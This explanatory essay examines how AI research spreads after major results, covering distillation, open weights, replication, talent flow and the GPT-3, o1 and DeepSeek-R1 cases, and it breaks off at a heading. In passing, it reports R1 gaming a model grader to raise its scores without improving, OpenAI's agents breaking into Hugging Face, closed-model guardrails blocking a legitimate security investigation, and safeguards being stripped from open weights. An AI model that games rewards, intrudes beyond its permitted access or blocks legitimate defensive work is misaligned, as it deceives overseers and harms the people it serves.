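# How fast AI research spreads after a major result, and whether that spread can be governed

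## What spreads after an AI result, and by which routes

The diffusion of AI research is the spread of a result from the developer that first obtained it to other developers, in the form of papers, code, data, trained models or know-how. It differs from adoption, which is the use of finished AI products by businesses and the public. For example, a hospital adopts AI when it buys a chatbot, while diffusion occurs when a rival laboratory works out how to build the same chatbot.

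According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, the speed of diffusion affects which developer leads, by how much, and how many other actors stay in contention. It also affects how soon the leader reaches very powerful systems, because the leader borrows from others too.

Most of these results are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running it on data and repeatedly adjusting these numbers to improve its output. They measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, the language model that the American company OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

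### Five things that can spread

An artefact is anything produced by AI research that another actor can acquire. The most complete artefact is the trained model, which is a file. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model without training it, and running it costs far less than training. Rethink Priorities estimated that generating 150 million English words in one day with BLOOM, a freely downloadable model about the size of GPT-3, would require about $240 of computing, plus three months of setup by a good computer science graduate.

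Code is the software that developers use to prepare data and run the training. Reusing published code saves a great deal of engineering but does little to reduce computing costs. Several other developers, including Meta, built on Megatron-LM, the code that the chip maker Nvidia published for training large language models. Data is the text, images or worked examples used in training. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's raw dataset cost about $660,000, compared with tens of millions of dollars for all the computing.

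Algorithmic insights also spread. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that makes training cheaper or a model more capable, and it can be published in a paper or carried in someone's head. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and the amount of training data. Rethink Priorities estimates that this rule cut the compute cost of a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third.

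The last of the five things that spread is the knowledge that the result is possible, which a laboratory can reveal by launching a product even if it keeps its weights, code, data and method secret. For a strong competitor, this knowledge can be the most valuable of the five. DeepMind and Google's other AI teams already had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the conviction that such models would be so useful and that making them bigger would improve them so predictably. In the case studies, publicity about GPT-3's capabilities ranks first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software.

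### Seven routes

The simplest route is open publication, in which the original developer makes an artefact public or allows someone else to. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 when it released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this differs from open source, where the source code is public, though a model can be both. Users run open-weight models on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see what they do or stop them from removing the safeguards. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, therefore describes such capabilities as beyond any developer's control. There is also a serious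 case for open weights. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models as good as the attackers'. For example, CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, the guardrails on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so it used open-weight models instead.

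Replication means building a system that matches the original result, working from a description or demonstration of it. Meta's OPT-175B, for example, was an explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Rethink Priorities counts a system as a replication only if it has the same architecture, is trained from scratch, and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Many announced replications would fail this test. A partial replication matches the original only on some tasks or at a smaller scale, and counting partial replications as full ones causes much confusion about how fast AI spreads.

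More often, followers do incremental research. They make a modest change to a known method and end up with something comparable or better, without having meant to copy. Until OPT-175B appeared, this was the main way other developers got a model like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities counts nine such models, including DeepMind's Gopher, and none had widely available weights.

Two groups can also reach the same result independently, which is called multiple discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is a normal part of science, and *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) supports him with many examples among Nobel-winning papers. Of 80 papers annotated for the study, 34 acknowledged in their own text that another group had independently reached the same result. Another 30 were cases of the same researchers spreading one finding over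 several papers, which don't support Merton's claim. The annotation tested whether a map of citations can find simultaneous discoveries, so 34 in 80 doesn't show how common multiple discovery is in science at large.

The evidence is thinner for AI. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 design features that different groups invented three to five times each. One is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh some parts of a text against others. Under a stricter count that requires different fields of application and no shared authors, attention still has four origins. But neither count shows that the later inventors hadn't read the earlier work, which is a real possibility because AI researchers tend to read the same preprints. Rethink Priorities doubts that multiple discovery played much part in the spread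 of GPT-3-like models. Even so, it guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have discovered either the capability or the underlying scaling laws within about six months (90% interval: one to 18 months).

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can do this without the original model's paper, code or weights, as long as they can send it questions. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried in The Straits Times, describes an ordinary case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and put together 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers also routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic,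 the American developer of Claude, restrict it in their terms of service when the aim is a competing product.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest alleged case on record. It accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly accounts for over 13 million of these. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The figures deserve some caution because the attribution rests on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies and campaigns for chip export controls. How much distillation contributes is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models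 have narrowed the gap with US ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some know-how is never written down and spreads when people change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites older research on inventors and engineers, which found that firms acquired technology by hiring from knowledge-rich employers and absorbed less of it where rules restricted mobility. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) says that people hired from leading AI firms likewise bring those firms' tools and working habits with them. Employers evidently believe this. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that companies increasingly sue competitors and former staff, because engineers are scarce and other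 legal protection for AI technology is weak. For example, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple engineers in 2026, alleging that one of the engineers asked job candidates to bring real Apple parts to their interviews (Mondaq, *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*). The suit concerns consumer devices, not AI models, and OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

Theft is the remaining route, and it can overlap with the previous one. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a private account between May 2022 and April 2023, while founding an AI company in China. The pages described Google's custom chips and the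 software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer, but they did not include a trained model. Ding told investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology, but that claim does not show that he built one.

### How AI research reaches its readers

AI researchers mostly share their findings before referees have reviewed them, rather than waiting for a journal to approve them, as researchers in many other sciences do. They upload these unreviewed papers, called preprints, to arXiv, a free online archive. Its moderators check that a paper is on topic and in proper form but do not review its claims.

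According to arXiv's *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives by 14:00 US Eastern time from Monday to Thursday normally goes public at 20:00 the same day. The wait is at least six hours and can reach 78 around a weekend, or longer if a moderator or a holiday delays the paper. Since 20:00 in New York is 08:00 or 09:00 the next morning in Beijing, a Chinese laboratory can read the paper at the start of its working day, at the same time as everyone else and without a subscription. Authors cannot later withdraw arXiv's permission to distribute the work, because the *Submission Guidelines* require them to grant an irrevocable licence.

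Peer review follows at conferences, largely in public. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied one of the biggest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025. ICLR accepts between 26% and 33% of submissions, and the website OpenReview shows the review scores and decisions for all of them. Many rejected papers remain available as preprints. Huang also used citation links to score how far each paper redirected later work, and found no detectable difference between the averages for accepted and rejected papers. That score covers only 62% of submissions, and rejected papers that nobody reposted are hard to trace, so the comparison probably makes rejected papers look more influential than they are. Still, conference review would come too late to contain risky results, because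 the papers would already be public.

Code usually goes onto GitHub, a site for sharing software, and trained models and datasets onto Hugging Face. Authors can release the paper, code and model weights on the same day, but nothing obliges them to. Companies often announce a result with a blog post and a product, and leave out the method.

### Where someone could intervene

The earliest point at which spread can be limited is the decision whether to do the research. If a developer never obtains a result, the result can't spread from that developer through publication, sale, theft or any other route. Other developers can still discover it independently, so proposals to intervene at this point tend to call for coordinated restraint, in which several actors agree to delay or withhold research, training or release.

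The method spreads next, through publication. A lab can keep the method from others by withholding the paper, but once a product is on sale, they know the result is possible and can begin to distil the model by training their own on its outputs.

A developer can keep a model's weights and sell access over the internet, which preserves some oversight until the weights are published. Staged release is an intermediate option in which the developer publishes a result or model in steps, with the most capable version last, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

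The fourth point is access to compute, which Rethink Priorities considers the most promising. In its case studies, getting enough compute was the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by getting the expertise. It estimates that an average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% interval of three to 81. Chips are also physical goods that customs officers can count, unlike algorithmic insights. The objection is that distillation lets developers get more out of fewer chips, and Reuters reports that it could therefore undercut American curbs on chip sales to China. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for the curbs, because extracting capabilities on a large scale itself takes advanced chips. Both could be right, since distillation could weaken the curbs without making them useless.

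Closing one route often delays a follower less than it seems to, because the follower will take whichever remaining route is quickest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor could replicate a published method in five months, distil the product in eight, or rediscover the idea in twelve. Withholding the paper then delays the competitor by three months, and keeping the product off the market as well adds four more. Preventing distillation while the paper stays public causes no delay, because replication is already faster.

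Replication times also shrink as the field advances. In what Rethink Priorities calls a diffusion cascade, other developers publish datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of their methods, which make it feasible to replicate a closed model even though its owner released nothing.

To stop diffusion, someone would have to close every route to every capable actor and keep them closed, whereas slowing it only requires lengthening the quickest route. The usual measure of slowing is the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and another actor or group matching it. A leader considering a pause needs to know the catch-up time instead, which is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped advancing. Adding six months to the lag might be enough if the aim is to repair vulnerable software before attackers get the same tools, but it fails if the aim is that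 nobody else should ever have the capability.

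## Publication records and surveys: how fast follow-up papers appear, and why authors hurry

Diffusion speed is easiest to track through published papers, because every preprint carries a date and anyone can count them. But a paper can describe a system that performs badly, or one that does well only on the tests its authors chose, so paper counts don't show how fast working capabilities spread. They also miss unpublished research. If the leading laboratories stopped publishing tomorrow, the field would appear to slow down even if their work continued as before.

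### The first months after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 is a good test case because it came out on a known date in January 2025 and many researchers wanted to build on it. DeepSeek's paper, published with the weights, describes two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on worked examples, in this case long step-by-step solutions. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and developers adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek did not release the data or settings for either, so other researchers had to work out much of the method themselves.

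By May 2025 enough groups had tried to replicate R1 for Zhang and colleagues to write a survey of the results. Their table of fine-tuning datasets lists eight projects besides DeepSeek's own, with between 817 and 1.4 million examples each. Eight in about four months is a minimum, because the table isn't a full count and other groups were working on the reinforcement-learning half of the method. But the eight projects weren't independent. All their datasets contain solutions that R1 generated, so the groups were distilling R1 at least as much as they were replicating its method. Many also took their problems from the same public collection, NuminaMath.

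Only two of the eight projects' reports mention properly checking the training data for problems that also appear in the standard tests. Light-R1, one of the two, reports that several of the other datasets contain problems from MATH500, a widely used mathematics test. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without reasoning well, so dating a capability from the first paper with a high score may place it too early.

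Papers that only used DeepSeek's models accumulated more slowly. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a literature review, found 371 publications, with none in January 2025 and a peak of 70 in November, the last month it covers. These papers apply a finished model to medical questions, so they are evidence of adoption, not diffusion. Part of the slow growth is probably due to the reviewers' use of PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science, which mostly index journals. Peer review can delay a journal article by months.

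In R1's case, journal publication lagged well behind follow-up work. The first peer-reviewed account of the model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, four months after the survey of attempts to reproduce it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the *Nature* account.

### How soon a model's use peaks

One famous model may not be typical. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) covers 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023 and 108,514 papers that cite them. Most citations are just background, so Trišović used another language model to classify each citation, based on the sentences around it, by whether the authors had used the cited model to produce their results. About 22,500 papers had used a cited model this way. Trišović then counted the papers that used each model in each year and fitted a curve to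 the counts to find the model's age when use peaked.

| Release year | Models in the fit | Years of data | Age at which use peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 years |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 years |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 years |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 years |

Across individual models, each later year of release is associated with a 27% shorter time to peak use and a 23% shorter period in which use stays above half its peak.

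The trend toward earlier peaks in use looks solid, but its exact rate is much less certain. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 can't show a peak at four years, and Trišović leaves out models whose use was still rising. Leaving out these slower models could make recent ones look faster, but only one of the 21 models from 2023 was still rising. When Trišović keeps only models with at least four years of data, the yearly shortening in time to peak drops from 27% to about 18%. The 1.5-year figure for 2023 is the least certain, since it comes from fitting a parabola to three yearly points, and a parabola can pass through any three points.

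These numbers also mostly measure adoption. A sociologist who uses GPT-4 to sort interview transcripts counts as a user. Retraining a model's weights is much closer to diffusion in the sense used here, but Trišović estimates that only about 0.41% of citing papers involve retraining. The classifier mislabels 1.8% of background sentences as retraining, so it is too inaccurate to track something so rare.

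Trišović's study compares too few closed models to show whether withholding weights slows a model's spread. Trišović reports that openness matters far less than release year, but 53 of the 55 models in the breakdown by openness had open weights.

The study does give a reason for authors to hurry. Someone writing about a 2019 model had about four years before most users began to move on. For a 2022 model, they had two years to do the research, write the paper and get it through review. The sample includes no models from after 2023, so we can't tell from it whether the window has kept shrinking.

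### How many people are placed to follow

How fast a result spreads also depends on how many researchers are working on related problems, and that number has grown a lot. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) counts new arXiv papers whose main subject is computer science. There were 114,533 from January to October 2025 and 156,364 in the same months of 2026, an increase of 36.5%. In October 2026 there were 20,240, or about 650 a day. Some of this growth is probably because language models make papers easier to write, so the amount of research has probably grown less than the number of papers.

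More of these people are also working on the same topics. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.18 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. From each abstract they took the ten most distinctive keywords, meaning those frequent in that abstract but uncommon in the others. They then calculated how unevenly each year's papers were spread over the keywords, using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It is zero if every keyword appears in the same number of papers and close to one if a few keywords account for nearly all appearances.

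For more than 25 years the coefficient stayed at about 0.26, through the rise of the web and the deep-learning boom that began in 2012. It started to climb in 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and reached 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more unequal, with their coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. Language models could explain some of the later rise in the first coefficient by making abstracts sound alike, but the climb began five years before ChatGPT. Trišović cites an estimate that language models had altered up to 17.5% of computer-science papers by 2024.

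AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Lu and colleagues sort papers into AI, systems and theory, and their AI group includes work on QR codes, banknote recognition and classroom robots. Research on language models is therefore only part of the AI share.

They also tracked 3.7 million authors. They labeled each author each year by the group in which he or she had published most, and counted a change of label as a move. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81% ended in AI. Moves out of AI can account for at most the remaining 46.19%, so AI gained at least 70,000 more moves than it lost. But the count is noisy, because someone who publishes one or two papers a year on the border between AI and systems can change label repeatedly without changing interests.

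The study describes the typical newcomer as mid-career and moderately established, with the chance of moving into AI highest at age 31.8. This is odd, because the study counts age from a researcher's first publication, so 31.8 would mean someone who has been publishing for three decades. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, it's better not to rely on the study for who the newcomers are.

All of this measures concentration, which bears on speed only indirectly. Lu and colleagues don't measure the time between a result and the papers that follow it. Their closest measure is the share of nouns entering regular use for the first time. That share jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer, but fell back each time. A noun counts only if it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, so the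 method can't distinguish a response that took three months from one that took eleven.

Still, concentration probably speeds up followers. When a new training method appears, more people than before already have the right code, data and habits to try it the same week. Lu and colleagues conclude instead that crowding uses up the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough would need. Both could be true, in which case copying would get faster while original advances got rarer. Their evidence that original advances get rarer is thinner. It rests on the number of terms in use falling below a fitted growth curve at the end of each cycle, and they concede that the years since 2022 are too few for a definitive claim about language models.

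### What coming second costs

Scientists say they have been scooped when a rival publishes the same finding first. Fear of being scooped is an old explanation for haste in science, and *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how far the facts justify that fear in structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The field suits the question because two teams studying the same protein are after the same answer. The archive also holds finished results that never reached a journal, so a scooped project can stay in the data even if it is never published.

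The archive keeps each upload hidden until release, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects, in which separate teams uploaded the same structure before either could see the other's work. Since both teams had finished, any difference in how their papers fared should mostly come from the order of release. Chance alone didn't decide that order, and better teams may also tend to be faster. But Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' records and institutions, and report that the winner was very hard to predict.

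Coming second carried a moderate penalty. The losing project was 2.6% less likely to be published and nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Its paper received 21% fewer citations, which gave it 44% of the two papers' combined total, far from a winner-takes-all outcome. Most of the penalty arises at the journals. The citation gap shrinks to 4% when Hill and Stein compare papers within the same journal, so editors and referees seem to care much more than readers do about which paper came first.

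The effect on careers lasts longer. Five years later, scooped scientists were about 6% less likely to still be uploading structures, and their later work drew 20% fewer citations. The citation loss was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. This is probably the best available measure of how losing a race affects a young researcher, and the effect is large given that a few weeks can decide the race. An employer who picks candidates by citation counts would be partly rewarding good timing.

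The split in citations depends on the labs' reputations. When a well-known lab scooped an obscure one, it took 65% of the two papers' citations. When the obscure lab published first, it took only 46%, fewer than the well-known lab that came second. If AI works the same way, its best-known labs would have less need to hurry for scientific credit, because they would get most of the citations even when an obscure lab published first. But they also compete for customers, which the biology data don't cover.

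Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they thought the risks were, and the answers were far too gloomy:

| | What the biologists expected | What the archive shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival scoops a submitted paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing a scooped paper | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by a scooped paper | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first row by the last gives a rough estimate of the share of citations a paper can expect to lose to scooping. A biologist who believes the figures in the left-hand column expects to lose about 16%, while the true expected loss is about 0.6%. The biologist's estimate is roughly 25 times too high, even before counting the chance that the paper never appears.

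Authors hurry because they fear being scooped, whatever the actual odds. Kellogg Insight (2025), the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports on related work by Hill and Stein that compared proteins by how much competition they attracted. Teams working on the proteins that attracted the most competition uploaded their structures two months faster, and their work was significantly lower in quality.

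Losing a race early can also slow a team down and lead it to build on the winner's work. Some teams had done their first experiments but had not yet uploaded anything when the competing paper came out. They took 1.4 years longer to go from data collection to upload than teams that lost at the last moment. In that time they tended to add further structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and they were more likely to use the winner's structure as a starting point for solving their own.

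### Does this carry over to machine learning?

Two differences suggest that coming second does less harm in machine learning than in biology. A protein has one shape, but a second group with a similar training method can usually present it as a variant, test it on other tasks or show that it works at a larger scale. Publication decisions also matter less in machine learning. Journals account for most of the citation penalty in biology, whereas Huang's comparison suggests that a rejected machine learning paper can be as influential as an accepted one.

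Other differences between the fields give machine-learning researchers more reason to hurry. Four in five of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey rarely or never circulate a finding as a preprint, so a rival may not learn of it for months. Machine-learning researchers do share preprints, so they can find out at any moment that someone else has released the same result first, and holding a paper back for three months gives every competitor three more months to do so. A late paper on a familiar idea is also easy to overlook, because around 650 new computer-science papers appear each day. Publishing early and already being well known are among the few ways to get noticed.

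I would guess that the penalty is smaller in machine learning than in biology and that people exaggerate it at least as much, but no one can test this without a machine-learning equivalent of the Protein Data Bank.

### What researchers think of review before publication

Researchers can fear losing a race and still support checks. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people in 2019 who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought institutions should review machine-learning work for potential harms before publishing it. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates GPT-3 and almost everything else that has made the question urgent.

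An author could also sensibly support a rule that all institutions review papers, yet resist one that applies only at their own university. If only their university imposes a three-month review, they bear the whole risk of being scooped, whereas if everyone in the field waits three months, they bear hardly any extra risk. A less burdensome way to reduce the pressure is a grace period, which Hill and Stein note some journals now offer. During this period, the journal will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same finding.

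Review before publication would also need reviewers, and conferences already struggle to match papers with reviewers who know the subject. Lu and colleagues examined 73,089 reviews and found that reviewers' stated confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. The size of that fall is doubtful because ICLR is the only conference in their list with reviews from before 2021, so the early and late figures come from different sets of conferences.

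Several large conferences have responded by requiring authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated such a rule with 100 imaginary scientists, five of whom wrote far more than the rest. The stronger the rule, the more the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand and offer the result only as an illustration of what could happen. But a safety review that recruited reviewers the same way would have a similar problem, because the people who publish the most would be overrepresented among those judging whether to delay a paper.

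## Three timed cases of replication: GPT-3, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Dating the systems that others built in response to one famous result measures diffusion more directly than counting papers does. GPT-3, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are useful cases because their developers disclosed different things. OpenAI published GPT-3's method but kept the weights private. It let people use o1 but kept both the weights and the method private. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described part of the method.

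### GPT-3: a published method and withheld weights

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. According to Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, and Meta completed an explicit replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months.

The seven months run to December 2020, the date given in Gopher's own documentation. DeepMind did not publish the model until December 2021, partly by choice, so for a year the public did not know that anyone had overtaken GPT-3. Gopher also wasn't a copy of GPT-3, so the seven months show how quickly a well-equipped laboratory could reach the capability once it knew this was worth doing.

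OPT-175B only just counted as a replication of GPT-3. On the 14 benchmarks used to test both models, its accuracy was on average about 2% below GPT-3's, right at Cottier's threshold for a replication. He acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a threshold of 1% would have left him with no successful replication. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when he wrote.

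Cottier's estimates of what the original and the copy cost help explain the long wait. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

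The cost of the final training run fell to about a seventh in two years. Much of the saving came from hardware, since Meta's Nvidia A100 chips can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. Published insights and free software also made the engineering easier. In total, a follower who waited two years paid about an eighth of what the pioneer did. Waiting for costs to fall may explain some of the 23-month gap, though there is no evidence that Meta delayed for that reason.

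Compute and talent were the two main barriers, and more of one could partly make up for less of the other. Cottier estimates that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and machines to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a developer could have afforded more failed runs and would have needed only about four people with two years of combined experience in training models of a billion parameters or more. He is 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group built a publicly known model like GPT-3 by itself in the two years after the paper.

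The details in OpenAI's paper helped followers only modestly. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the weights. Rethink Priorities estimates that this shortened EleutherAI's project by one month, and that publishing every such setting saves a follower about 8% of the compute bill. OpenAI's omissions also had modest effects. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI, the weaker follower, by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. The lack of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. All of these delays are short compared with 23 months.

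If OpenAI had published nothing, Cottier allows six months for someone else to discover either GPT-3's capability or the scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size. A rival system might have taken longer, because someone who found only the laws would still have had to build the model.

This six-month figure is a judgement about what would have happened under different circumstances. Cottier warns that many of his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence, and that his estimates often span a factor of ten. He also did most of the research between April and August 2022, on a small set of similar language models.

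The capability took even longer to become available to everyone. Meta shared OPT-175B's weights only with researchers it approved. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

### o1: a demonstration without a method

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 (David Meyer, *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*, Fortune, 2025). Unlike earlier chatbots, o1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI sold access to the model without publishing its weights or training method.

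DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months later. The research organisation Epoch AI judged R1 and o1 roughly level. DeepSeek reported scores for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be a little better overall, because developers tend to choose comparisons that suit their own model.

The lag may have been shorter than four months. DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 labelled 1217, presumably for 17 December 2024. If the September version was weaker, R1 matched performance that had been public for only five weeks when R1 came out. On the other hand, neither figure includes the time when OpenAI had the capability but had not yet shown it to anyone.

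Zhang and colleagues list QwQ, from Alibaba's Qwen team, among the reasoning models and cite a version from 2024. At least one developer besides DeepSeek therefore had a model of this type within four months, although this doesn't show that it was as good as o1.

Anyone who tried o1 could learn that step-by-step reasoning was worth the extra computing, but not how OpenAI had trained the model to do it. Records of o1's reasoning would have been especially useful to copy. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into a competent reasoner by fine-tuning it on a limited number of records of step-by-step reasoning. It suggests this is why a company like OpenAI might want to keep such records secret.

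DeepSeek also had a long head start. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. It worked on the design of its base models throughout 2024 and released V3, the model R1 was built on, that December. According to Epoch AI, most of the difficulty in building a reasoning model like R1 is getting a base model as good as V3.

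The final training took less than 12 days. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 more hours to train R1. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, including the preparation of training data and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This leaves out salaries, preliminary experiments and V3 itself, whose main training run Epoch AI estimates cost about $5.3 million. A well-prepared competitor therefore took four months, and a laboratory without a model like V3 would have needed longer.

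OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek took a shortcut by training on o1's outputs, in breach of OpenAI's terms of use. The supplement says that DeepSeek trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. These answers probably came from older models, because the training text ends in July 2024, before o1 was public.

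DeepSeek may still have used o1's outputs at a later stage. R1-Zero is evidence against their having played a large role, because DeepSeek says it trained R1-Zero without any worked examples. Other groups have since found that the same approach works on models that DeepSeek had no part in. This makes DeepSeek's account plausible but doesn't prove what went into R1.

### How a model learns from answers that a program can check

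DeepSeek's approach is the reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards that so many groups tried to reproduce. The fullest description is in *Nature*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It starts with a base model and repeats the following loop:

1. Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming-contest problems. It left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check automatically.
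2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each problem. Each attempt contains some reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed format.
3. A program scores the attempts. For mathematics, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. There is also a small separate check that the model has used the right format.
4. The program compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary.
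5. Training adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps the model from veering off.

In symbols, attempt *i* with score *r*ᵢ receives the advantage *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. A base model must therefore solve some of the problems before training starts, which is one reason V3 mattered so much.

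No one showed R1-Zero how to reason. It learned to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches because answers like these were more often correct. Guo and colleagues tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a number. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The method depends on a reliable check. Reinforcement learning was already commonly used to make chatbots helpful and polite. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that judgements of those qualities are subjective, whereas a program can verify answers in mathematics and code. When DeepSeek used another model to grade helpfulness, R1 learned to raise its grades without getting better, and its performance on programming problems fell.

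R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. According to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek dealt with this by starting again from the base model with a few thousand readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on a larger set of reasoning and general tasks, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

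DeepSeek then distilled R1 by using the larger fine-tuning set, about 800,000 examples, to train six smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had already released with open weights. These distilled models became the usual target for other groups, because R1 has 671 billion parameters and is far more expensive to work with.

### The attempts to replicate R1

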